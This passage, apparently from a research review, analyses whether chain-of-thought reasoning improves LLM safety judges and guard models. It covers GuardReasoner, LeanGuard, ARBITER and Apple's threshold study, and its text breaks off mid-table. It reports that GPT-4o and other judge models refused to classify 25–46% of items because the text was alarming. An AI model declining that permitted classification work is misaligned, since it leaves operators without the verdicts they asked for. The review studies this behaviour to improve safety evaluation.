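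### GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges

In early 2025, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4o with and without instructions to think step by step, as baselines for their own guard model. Both models are now old, but this is still the best-known comparison of its kind. All figures are F1 scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, six sets | 70.0 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
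| – ToxicChat | 64.5 | 73.4 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| – OpenAI Moderation | 62.3 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| – WildGuardTest | 80.9 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Harmful responses, five sets | 69.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| – XSTest-Resp | 65.1 | 86.9 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Refusals, two sets | 81.7 | 83.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

On harmful prompts, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 8 points and GPT-4's by 0.3. About nine-tenths of GPT-4o's gain comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which were not designed to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On WildGuardTest, which does include such prompts by design, GPT-4o gained 1.9 points and GPT-4 0.7. GPT-4o's 8-point gain is therefore mostly better average agreement with labels on ordinary text.

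Results on XSTest-Resp are more encouraging. GPT-4o's score rose from 65.1 to 86.9 when it was told to think step by step. Since the set has 368 harmless and 78 harmful responses, the first score means at most about 84 false alarms, and the second at most about 24. False alarms may have fallen a lot, although fewer misses could also have raised the score. But GPT-4 scored 91 without being told to reason, so a good judge evidently doesn't need written reasoning to do well on this set.

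Scores for nominally the same judge also vary between papers. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 69.5 for GPT-4 with chain of thought on five of the six prompt sets, whereas Liu and colleagues' figures for those five sets average 76.6. GPT-4 reasoned in both papers, yet its scores on OpenAI Moderation differ by 18 points, which is more than GPT-4o gained from reasoning on that set.

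### When the judge declines to judge

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the models often refused to give a verdict, apparently because the text they had to classify was alarming. Across the three tasks, GPT-4o declined 37% of items on average and GPT-4 declined 25%. The rates for o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were between 40% and 46%. Liu and colleagues counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful", or of "refusal" in the refusal-detection task.

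Because refusals to judge harmless prompts count as false alarms, reasoning can raise a model's score without improving its judgment. ToxicChat has 2,491 harmless prompts and 362 harmful ones. Suppose a judge classifies every prompt correctly, except for 399 harmless ones (16%) that it declines to judge. Its F1 is 2 × 362 / (2 × 362 + 399), or 64.5, which is GPT-4o's score without reasoning. If new instructions cut the refusals to 262, its F1 rises to 73.4, which is GPT-4o's score with reasoning. So 137 fewer refusals could account for the whole nine-point gain.

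GPT-4o surely made some real mistakes too, so this is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues don't report separate refusal rates for the runs with reasoning, so readers can't calculate the true share from their paper. GPT-4 refused less often than GPT-4o and gained almost nothing, which would fit if refusals explained GPT-4o's gain. But GPT-4 also started from a higher score, and two models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

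Refusing to judge a message is much like a keyword-driven error, because asking whether a message is harmful is harmless even when the message contains a threat. If reasoning made GPT-4o refuse less often, it may have helped the model treat the text as something to classify rather than act on. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as telling harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble them.

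Refusals remain a problem with newer models, though researchers now handle them better. Content filtering kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from giving a usable verdict on more than 10% of items from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, so Alloula and colleagues left it out of that comparison instead of counting the failures as verdicts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to score the items that the judge's provider blocked, and none of the paper's comparisons between models changed.

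### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Some open models let the user turn reasoning on or off, which avoids comparing different models. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The judge sees a request and two responses, and picks the better response. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 50%. They also tried giving the non-reasoning judge seven worked examples or a written rubric. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the safety pairs of RewardBench, a public test for judges:

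| Model size | Direct verdict | Reasoning first | Direct, with seven examples | Direct, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| 4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 95.3 |

In the paper's main result, reasoning adds about 10 points, mostly from categories other than safety. On pairs that test mathematics and code, it raised the 4B model's score from 77.1 to 96.1. On safety, it barely changed the scores of the two smaller models and added 3.5 points for the largest, correcting 6.2% of the verdicts and changing 2.7% from right to wrong. A multilingual version of the test showed a similar gain for the 4B model, from 78.6 to 83.0.

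A rubric improved the two larger models' judgments far more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a specific policy, and a model can't work out an unstated policy by thinking harder. However, the comparison favors the rubric because they wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark, which gave the judge guidance suited to each kind of case. A judge of live traffic wouldn't have that help. The researchers also don't report results for a judge with both a rubric and reasoning, the setup most operators would want.

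Some of the safety rubrics cover needless refusals of safe prompts, so lookalikes probably affect these scores. But the paper gives one accuracy for the whole category, which could rise without any improvement on lookalikes. The judge also compares two responses, which is easier in one respect than screening because it never has to decide whether a single request is unsafe. Apple's *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) is closer to screening, since it tests untuned Llama and Qwen models on assigning safe or unsafe labels, with and without reasoning.

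### Apologies, length and formatting

Models that judge responses may also rely on surface cues, such as the apologies that often begin safe responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general models for this. They collected responses to 576 safety-related prompts and paired each response with a copy that differed in one irrelevant feature. In one pair, the copy begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but then gives all the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The two versions are equally unsafe, so the judge should call a tie.

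Most judges preferred the apology. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it (wins minus losses) was 97% of pairs, GPT-4o's was 83% and Llama 3 70B's was 66%. Cohere's Command R had a net preference of −49%, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. The judges that preferred the apology made much the same mistake as the phrase search that took an apology about a dead hamster for a refusal, but here the error hides harm.

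The effect is smaller in realistic comparisons. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order changed it by up to 29 points. Longer wording with the same meaning changed win rates by at most 2 points. Judges that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably more robust, so average agreement can't replace a test of this kind.

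Other work finds that style affects the verdict when the judge labels one response at a time. When Eiras and colleagues changed features such as the style of a response, some judges' rate of missed harm rose by up to 24 percentage points. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that refusals often have a different format from helpful answers, so a judge's formatting bias can distort its safety scores.

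Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that chain of thought might help a judge ignore such features, but they didn't test it. Jayarao and colleagues tested related biases in Qwen3 4B by measuring how often its verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change. On safety pairs, reasoning raised this rate from 88.9% to 93.4% when they swapped the order of the responses, and from 90.3% to 93.7% when they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. For three other additions, such as a sentence about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, the gains were about 1.5 points or less. The largest gain, from 73.9% to 83.5%, was in not being swayed by longer responses, but that test left out the safety pairs.

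Studies of judging in general reach similar conclusions, with limits. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are less easily swayed than non-reasoning models, though judges in general still favor longer and more attractively formatted answers. The models also differ in training, so reasoning may not be what makes them more robust. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models' advantage is clearest on questions of fact, and that text imitating reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", significantly influences their verdicts. A judge that reasons can evidently become sensitive to new surface cues while becoming less sensitive to some of the old ones.

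This evidence doesn't show how reasoning affects the apology effect, the largest bias recorded in safety judges. Repeating Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test with the same judges told to reason first would answer that question with little effort.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

Telling a model to think step by step also changes the wording of its prompt, and wording alone can change the model's verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used them to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 label six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Depending on the prompt, Claude labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

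Half the prompts instructed the judge to break each response into claims and assess them one by one, a structured form of explicit reasoning. The other half asked for a single overall assessment. On average, the judge labeled 10.7% of responses harmful with the claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% with the overall prompts. Rewording a prompt while keeping its structure had a much larger effect, averaging 10.8 points across the six models. Someone who tried only one prompt of each type could easily have mistaken the effect of wording for an effect of reasoning.

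Most of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 40 points between prompts, compared with less than 6 in every other category. Wording therefore seems to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompts were more accurate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of AI agents. These judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in it. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt with reasoning and one without, so some of GPT-4o's gain could have come from the wording rather than the reasoning.

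### How general judges handle lookalikes

When general models screened text in *Safety-Flag* (2026), they flagged 33% of harmless items on average, more than any of the four dedicated guards. In one example, a model flagged a harmless statement that someone made about themselves. In another, OLMo-2-7B failed to flag a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The dedicated guards, however, could miss more harm when it fell outside their documented coverage.

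Topic can also mislead judges of responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 of a judge's labels and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or offered safe alternatives. The researchers blame surface cues about the topic, which makes this one of the clearest signs of keyword-driven errors in a safety judge. These errors also run opposite to the apology effect, because the judge gave the refusals too little weight.

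Alloula and colleagues provide the most direct test on prompts. Their 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese include 469 safe ones, all written to resemble unsafe requests, as in XSTest. Thirteen judges, three of them specialized for safety, averaged 67% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items, so guessing gives 50%. About half the prompts depend on local knowledge, but explaining the local terms did not consistently help, so unfamiliar slang probably isn't the main cause of the errors.

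The researchers then changed the policy so that any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Balanced accuracy fell to 58%. Under the same policy, renaming the classes from "unsafe" and "safe" to "1" and "2" raised it to 68%. The judges could evidently apply the new rule, but their trained idea of safety interfered. Under the ordinary policy, neutral labels raised accuracy by only one point, so the word "unsafe" doesn't explain the judges' usual trouble with lookalikes.

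Alloula and colleagues instructed every judge not to explain its answers, so these results are a baseline for judging without written reasons. Rerunning the prompts with an instruction to reason first, and counting errors on the 469 safe ones separately, would test the claim about lookalikes far more directly than the GPT-4o comparison.

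## Do guard models that reason first beat those that only give a label?

Telling a general model to think step by step changes its prompt and sometimes affects whether it answers. Guard models allow a cleaner test because researchers can train the same guard with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute large gains in their guard, GuardReasoner, to reasoning, but Na found that reasoning did not improve accuracy.

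### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

Liu and colleagues begin with four public datasets (WildGuard's, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat) that contain labels but no reasons. The training then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a user's prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and writes short steps of reasoning that lead to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with about 3.6 steps each.
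2. A Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters learns to write these reasons and then the labels, given only the prompt and the response.
3. The trained model answers each training example several times, with some randomness. If it gets some answers right and others wrong, the example counts as hard. Three more models, trained on different mixes of the datasets, repeat the search and find further hard examples.
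4. For each hard example, the researchers pair a correct answer with a wrong one, both with their reasons, and train the model to prefer the correct one. They use a version of DPO, the preference method that Jin and colleagues compared with CADA. The 8B model trained on about 15,000 such pairs.

GPT-4o would receive the label "harmless" for the question about killing a Python process. It might then write that a process is a running program, that programmers stop processes all the time, and that nobody could get hurt.

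Step 2 minimizes the following loss, where X is the prompt, S the response, R the reasons and Y the labels:

loss = −log P(R, Y | X, S) = −log P(R | X, S) − log P(Y | R, X, S)

The first term on the right trains the model to reproduce the reasons GPT-4o wrote. The second trains it to pick the correct labels given those reasons, which is nearly trivial because GPT-4o wrote them to support those labels. Most of what the model learns about harm must therefore come from the first term, which teaches it which label the reasons should support for a given request. At test time, the only reasons it has are its own, and they may support the wrong label.

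In step 4, each hard example gets a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, with higher weights for examples the model got wrong more often. This range is narrow, so training focuses on hard cases mainly by leaving out the easy ones.

The finished 8B GuardReasoner model averages an F1 of 84.09 across 13 datasets, almost 21 points above Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base model. But Meta used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. GuardReasoner's lead over GPT-4o with chain of thought is 5.74 points in the abstract but 5.47 in the paper's table (84.09 against 78.62).

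### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline?

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Liu and colleagues report these F1 scores for the 8B model:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
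| Reasons and labels | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| Reasons and labels, then preferences | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

Preference training adds only 0.7 points to the average, so the important comparison is between the second and third rows. Training on reasons raised F1 by 14.2 points on prompts, 33.1 on refusals and 0.3 on responses. Refusals therefore account for about 70% of the average gain. Recognizing that a chatbot has declined a request is a different skill from judging harm, so most of this gain is irrelevant to keyword-driven errors.

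The label-only baseline is also surprisingly bad. It scored 87.65 on refusals when trained on WildGuard's data alone, but 31 points lower after the researchers added the other three datasets. They describe the baselines with and without the extra data as comparable. That is fair for the reported averages at 1B and 3B, but at 8B the extra data lowered the average by 11 points.

Missing labels may explain the drop. WildGuard's dataset includes refusal labels, but the other three datasets have only harm labels. A model trained on the mixture may have learned from blank or default labels in about a third of its examples. According to Na, every example in GuardReasoner's reasoning dataset has all three labels, so the reasoning model may have been trained on extra labels as well as reasons.

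A fairer test takes the better of the two label-only scores for each task. At 8B, these scores average 80.56, which cuts the gain from training on reasons from 15.9 points to 2.8. The gain is about 2 points at 1B and 3B. This method slightly favors the label-only side, because no single model achieved all three scores. On refusals, though, the 1B and 3B label-only models trained on WildGuard's data beat the versions trained on reasons.

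Most of the remaining gain at 8B is a 6-point improvement on prompts, and better label-only training might have achieved some of that. WildGuard, a 7B label-only guard trained on the same data as the model in the first row, scores 77.99 on prompts, almost 4 points higher than that model. Its different base model could also explain the difference.

The published table also has at least one error. At 1B, the three scores for the label-only model with all four datasets average 72.28, not the printed 74.71. The paper's claim that reasons added 6.3 points at this size is based on the printed figure.

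### LeanGuard's same-base comparison

Na trained two versions of each base model on GuardReasoner's dataset, one to write the reasons and then the labels, and the other to give only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimizer and schedule. Na trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged F1 over the same three tasks that Liu and colleagues used.

| Base model | Parameters | Reasons, then labels | Labels only |
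|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220M | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M | cannot write text | 82.90 |

The reason-first and label-only versions tie on Llama. On T5, an older and smaller model, writing reasons lowers the score by 7 points. Na suspects that T5's mistakes build up as it writes, and treats this result only as supporting evidence. ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and turns it into a representation that a simple classifier can use to pick a label. Na released the ModernBERT version as LeanGuard. It beats both Llama versions with a third of the parameters, but Na doesn't attribute this to leaving out the reasons, because ModernBERT also had more modern pretraining.

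Both papers describe training Llama 3.2 1B on nearly the same examples, so their results can be compared. The bottom right figure comes from Na's own evaluation of the GuardReasoner model that Liu and colleagues released.

| Llama 3.2 1B, average F1 | GuardReasoner experiments | LeanGuard experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.71 | 81.42 |
| Reasons and labels | 81.01 | 81.35 |
| Reasons and labels, then preferences | 81.98 | 82.05 |

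The two papers' results differ by no more than half a point for the models that reason, but by almost 7 points for the label-only model. At this size, then, the apparent benefit of reasoning comes almost entirely from a weak label-only baseline, since Na trained a much better one. The same could be true at 8B, where the baseline looks even worse, but Na didn't train a model of that size.

### How far does the tie extend?

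A difference of 0.07 points is far smaller than the experiment could detect. Na reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between runs, so with three runs of each version, the true difference could be almost a point in either direction. The result rules out a gain as large as the 6 points Liu and colleagues reported for a 1B model, but not a small one.

Larger models might also make better use of reasoning, as the largest of Jayarao and colleagues' three judges did, and a 1.24B model may be too small to reason well. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3B either, but no one trained a 3B model both with and without reasoning for that comparison. Na instead compares the released GuardReasoner-3B, which averages 82.50, with the 395M encoder, which averages 82.90. Those two models differ in architecture, pretraining and training schedule, so we can't tell from their scores how well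 a 3B Llama would have done if trained on labels alone.

Na also trained the models lightly, making one pass through the data and, for the larger models, adjusting only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA). Liu and colleagues made three passes and updated every parameter. Learning to write sound reasons is harder than learning to give three labels, so it could need more training. But the released GuardReasoner-1B, which had that extra training plus the preference stage, scored only 0.6 points higher than Na's label-only Llama. Longer training also raised the encoder's score, to 83.37.

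Comparing guard models built on the same base model can also hide effects that cancel out. Training on reasons may help the model, but it also leaves less of the training for the label itself. A tie could mean that neither change affected performance, or that the benefit and the harm were about equal.

Errors in the test labels limit both papers. Liu and colleagues had three annotators recheck the cases where GuardReasoner 8B disagreed with the labels, and correcting the labels raised its average F1 from 84.09 to 90.98. The corrected figure is biased because the annotators saw the model's verdicts and explanations and rechecked only its apparent errors. Still, if even half of the corrections were right, label errors affect F1 more than reasoning plausibly could.

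Na suggests that the tie could mean either that guards don't need to reason or that current benchmarks are too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. The encoder still reached 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data, which fits the second interpretation. Na also presents evidence that the model's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasons, and that reasoning guards catch less harm when the false positive rate is kept strictly low.

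### Do long reasons drown out the label?

A month later, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) published *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, the closest thing to a reply from the builders of a reasoning guard. They don't cite Na, but they acknowledge that reasoning guards haven't consistently beaten other guards, and they point to a flaw in the usual training method that could explain why.

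Standard training averages the loss over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens for each request, while its label-only counterpart writes about 17. If the labels and their formatting take up the same 17 tokens in both, they account for less than 7% of the reasoning model's training signal, and the rest trains it to imitate the wording of the reasons.

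Their guard, ARBITER, changes both the reasons and the loss. It first writes the best case that a request is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and then a comparison of the two, in at most 88 tokens. For the Python question, the first case might be that the user wants to stop a program, and the second might be that the word "kill" suggests violence. The base model wrote its own training examples without seeing the correct labels. The researchers object to GuardReasoner's approach because a teacher model given the correct label will only produce arguments for that label.

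The new loss averages each part of the output separately and then adds the parts together:

loss = label + harmful phrases + 0.5 × winning case + 0.1 × reasons + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

The alignment term rewards comparisons whose internal representation resembles that of the correct case. The label now counts ten times as much as all the reasons combined, however long they are.

Islam and colleagues tested these changes on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained every version separately on Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's data and ToxicChat, then tested each resulting model on all three datasets. The table gives the average F1 over the three test sets, calculated from their results.

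| Version | Trained on Aegis 2.0 | Trained on WildGuard | Trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, standard loss | 79.4 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Simple reasoning, standard loss | 74.1 | 78.6 | 56.6 |
| Simple reasoning, new loss | 80.2 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Both cases, standard loss | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Both cases, new loss (ARBITER) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.7 |

With the standard loss, simple reasoning did worse than no reasoning in all nine combinations of training and test data. In the worst case, with training and testing both on ToxicChat, F1 fell from 81 to 53. Both kinds of guard used the same 8B base model, which is much larger than Na's, and the results favor the label-only guard even more clearly.

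The new loss mostly reverses this. ARBITER beats the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, by 1.5 points on average. Simple reasoning with the new loss beats it in seven, by 0.6 points on average. If Na's reasoning models used the standard loss, as seems likely, it may have hurt their results too.

However, Islam and colleagues did not train a non-reasoning model with the new loss. Their non-reasoning model writes the label, a list of the phrases that make the request harmful, and a fair amount of formatting, so the label makes up only a small part of its standard loss too. Reweighting might improve this model by a point or two, which would be enough to erase ARBITER's lead. The experiment shows that a reasoning guard needs a suitable loss, but not that it beats a label-only guard trained with the same loss.

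Models trained on WildGuard's data did slightly better on average without reasoning, mainly because of their ToxicChat scores. But ARBITER trained on ToxicChat beat the non-reasoning version by 6 points on Aegis 2.0, a dataset neither model had trained on. Reasoning may be more useful when test data differs from training data, and Islam and colleagues cite a controlled study by NVIDIA that found better generalization with reasoning.

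### The missing test on lookalikes

The averages in the GuardReasoner and LeanGuard papers could hide large differences on lookalikes. Both papers use the same 13 datasets, which include responses to XSTest's questions but not the questions alone as prompts. Liu and colleagues report one separate result on XSTest, where GuardReasoner 8B had an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1. They compare it with R2-Guard, a guard based on logical rules that scored 88.2, but not with a label-only version of GuardReasoner.

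On WildGuardTest, the only prompt set that deliberately includes lookalikes, GuardReasoner 8B scores 89.2 and the label-only WildGuard scores 88.9. These scores also depend on harmful prompts and disguised requests, so the two models could still differ on lookalikes alone. But the scores provide no evidence that reasoning produces a large improvement.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) suggests that reasoning could help when a prompt's intent is ambiguous, as it is in many lookalikes. Na compares ResponseGuard, a 2B label-only guard for text and images, with a 3B version of GuardReasoner. Both were trained on the same data, but their base models differ. ResponseGuard is slightly better on responses, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, while the reasoning guard leads on prompts by 78.7 to 75.9. Most of that lead comes from images, and on text prompts it shrinks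 to about a point. It is only 0.4 points on WildGuardTest, less than on ToxicChat, which has no designed lookalikes. If reasoning were especially good at handling lookalikes, we would expect a larger lead on WildGuardTest than on ToxicChat.

More direct evidence comes from guards that can give their labels with or without reasons. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an 8B guard of this kind and also tests IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which has the same option. The table shows F1 on XSTest's 450 prompts, followed by recall and FPR over all 11 of the paper's test sets for harmful content.

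| Guard | Mode | F1 on XSTest prompts | Recall, all sets | FPR, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | Label only | 0.94 | 89% | 11% |
| AprielGuard | Reasons first | 0.91 | 87% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Label only | 0.86 | 90% | 15% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Reasons first | 0.87 | 88% | 16% |

AprielGuard gave roughly a dozen more wrong verdicts on XSTest when it wrote out its reasons first, while Granite Guardian's results there barely changed. The paper doesn't separate these errors into false alarms and misses. Across all the test sets, both guards missed slightly more harmful content and raised slightly more false alarms when they reasoned first.

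In each case the two modes share the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing out reasons at test time but doesn't show whether training on reasons helps. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on reasons written by a model that knew the correct labels, much as Liu and colleagues did. That training may also have improved the label-only mode, in which case a guard could benefit from reasons without writing them out.

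ARBITER has the best XSTest score among these guards. Islam and colleagues report an F1 of 95.6 for the version trained on WildGuard's data, which wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe questions and missed 6 of the 200 unsafe ones. They didn't publish a score for the same model without reasoning. They also treat XSTest as unlike the guard's training data, although that data includes lookalikes modelled on XSTest's ten types. On Aegis 2.0, the same guard flagged 38% of the harmless prompts. Differences in how the two datasets define harm probably explain part of that, but a guard can evidently do very well on XSTest and still raise many false alarms elsewhere.

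A much smaller guard performs nearly as well without writing out any reasons. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), Islam and Surdeanu train an encoder on WildGuard's data to label prompts and mark the words that make them unsafe. Their larger version has an F1 of 92.9 on XSTest, ahead of two 8B Llama Guard models. In most cases it also raises fewer false alarms than the same kind of model trained on labels alone. Learning which words matter in which prompts seems to reduce keyword-driven errors, even without written reasoning.

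## Does reasoning lower false alarms without missing more harm?

F1 measures a guard's performance at one threshold, usually the default. Reasoning and label-only guards nearly tie on F1, but they may perform differently at the stricter thresholds many operators need. A reasoning guard could also raise fewer false alarms just by flagging less, and it would then miss more harm.

### Why operators need strict thresholds

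A guard's score usually runs from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely harmful). Suppose five harmless requests score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and five harmful ones score 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags two of the harmless requests and four of the harmful ones. At 0.85, it flags no harmless requests and three harmful ones. Raising the threshold cuts the false positive rate (FPR) from 40% to zero but also lowers recall from 80% to 60%.

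If a service receives a million requests and 1% are harmful, there are 10,000 harmful requests and 990,000 harmless ones. Each percentage point of FPR then adds 9,900 false alarms, almost as many as there are harmful requests. A guard with perfect recall and an FPR of 10% would block 99,000 harmless requests along with the 10,000 harmful ones.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tests 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure because it rates missed harm as a greater risk than false alarms. That may be right for a service used by children or hospital patients, but recall means little without the false positive rate, because a guard that flags everything has perfect recall.

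### Apple's test of one guard in two modes

*Reasoning's Razor* (EACL 2026) is the most thorough study of reasoning at strict thresholds. The researchers, mostly at Apple, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the data that Liu and colleagues built for GuardReasoner, then ran the resulting guard model with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses.

In the reasoning mode, the guard writes its reasons, and the researchers then add the opening of a label field. In the other mode, they add it straight after the request. In both modes, they read the probabilities that the guard gives to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the sum of the two.

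At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning raised the guard's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but the guard with reasoning flagged 15.3% of harmless items. At thresholds high enough that the guard flagged at most 1% of harmless items, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

The table applies the study's average recall to the million requests above, which include 10,000 harmful ones.

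| FPR | False alarms | Harmful requests caught, with reasoning | Harmful requests caught, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 4,600 | 6,260 |
| 3% | 29,700 | 3,220 | 5,480 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 1,380 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 370 | 1,980 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, reasoning makes the guard miss 2,620 more harmful requests without reducing the number of false alarms. At its default threshold, the reasoning guard would catch 7,690 harmful requests but raise about 151,000 false alarms, or about 20 for every harmful request caught.

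These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers set a separate threshold for each test set, whereas a service would probably use one for all its traffic, and ordinary requests are often easier to judge than test items. Some sets are also very small. AegisSafetyTest has fewer than 130 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm, and one mislabeled prompt could change the result a lot. Still, reasoning lowered recall at 1% FPR on all nine sets.

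### Why confident mistakes are costly

A strict threshold works well if a guard's scores are less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Without reasoning, Apple's guard scored a fair number of items between 0.3 and 0.7, including many of its mistakes. With reasoning, it scored most items below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those it got wrong, a pattern the researchers call polarization.

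The way the score is calculated probably explains much of it. For a request X, an operator wants the probability that X is harmful. A reasoning guard could write many different chains of thought R about X, so this probability is an average over all of them:

P(harmful | X) = Σ P(R | X) × P(harmful | R, X), summed over all possible R

If 60 of 100 reasoning chains would end in "harmful", their average score is about 0.6. But the guard writes only one chain, and its label almost always matches that chain's conclusion, so the score is close to 0 or 1 and doesn't show how often other chains would end differently. Averaging the scores from many chains might recover that information, but it would take many times the compute. The Apple study doesn't test averaging.

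Na points out that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the items, so extreme scores don't lower it by themselves. Recall falls because too many harmless items rank above harmful ones. Operators can recalibrate a guard, for example so that 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are harmful, but the usual methods keep the ranking and so can't raise recall at that rate.

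The clearest example comes from the 446 responses to XSTest's questions, 78 of which are harmful. At a false positive rate of 5%, which allows 18 false alarms on this set, the guard caught 70 of the harmful responses without reasoning and 2 with it. So with reasoning, at least 19 harmless responses scored no lower than 76 of the harmful ones.

Reasoning hurt on this set even at the default threshold. The study's percentages imply that the guard got 68 responses wrong with reasoning, 66 of them false alarms. Without reasoning, it got 19 wrong in total, so reasoning more than tripled the false alarms. This set is closer to a test of lookalikes than most of the study's averages are.

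### How a harmless request came to look unsafe

To see when the guard becomes so confident, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. In one example from ToxicChat, a user asks for a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. An untuned model gave this request a 9% chance of being unsafe before it began to reason.

The score fell to almost zero while the model described the video as a creative project that could be educational. It jumped to 65% when the model wrote "However," before it had stated any objection. The score then rose and fell as the model wrote that context was missing. It rose to about 99% and stayed there after the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams.

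This doesn't look like a keyword-driven error, because the request contains no obviously alarming word and the model's first impression was correct. The reasoning seems to have created the mistake, much as o1's reasoning led it to refuse to write a study plan. The jump after "However" also suggests that the model can react to cues in its own writing.

The message "Hey, I have a query" similarly went from 0% to 99% as the model wrote that a harmful request might come next. A statement that Donald Trump's home address cannot be disclosed for security reasons went from 0% to 96% because the model wrote that it revealed sensitive information. The second case resembles a keyword-driven error, since the text mentions an address only to withhold it.

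The researchers also averaged these paths over many false alarms. The average score rose steadily, and they concluded that reasoning systematically makes models more confident in their errors. But averaging only false alarms makes a rise likely even if reasoning moves scores up and down at random. A false alarm is a harmless item that ends with a high score, so the average has to end high, and harmless items that started high and then fell are left out. A fair test would follow all harmless items, including those the model cleared.

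The video script shows something that does happen when a model reasons about harmless requests, but the study's counts for untuned Llama 3 8B suggest it isn't typical. Without reasoning, the model flagged 1,095 of 8,474 harmless items. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and caused 63 new false alarms, so it corrected about eleven false alarms for each one it created.

### Fewer false alarms, but more misses

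The counts for harmful items are much less favorable. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B caught 3,854 of 5,548. With reasoning, it missed 998 of those 3,854 and caught only 45 that it had missed without reasoning. The table shows the resulting rates for this model and for Qwen2.5 14B, the only other model for which the researchers published such counts.

| Untuned model | FPR, without reasoning | FPR, with reasoning | Harm missed, without reasoning | Harm missed, with reasoning |
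|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.9% | 5.3% | 30.5% | 47.7% |
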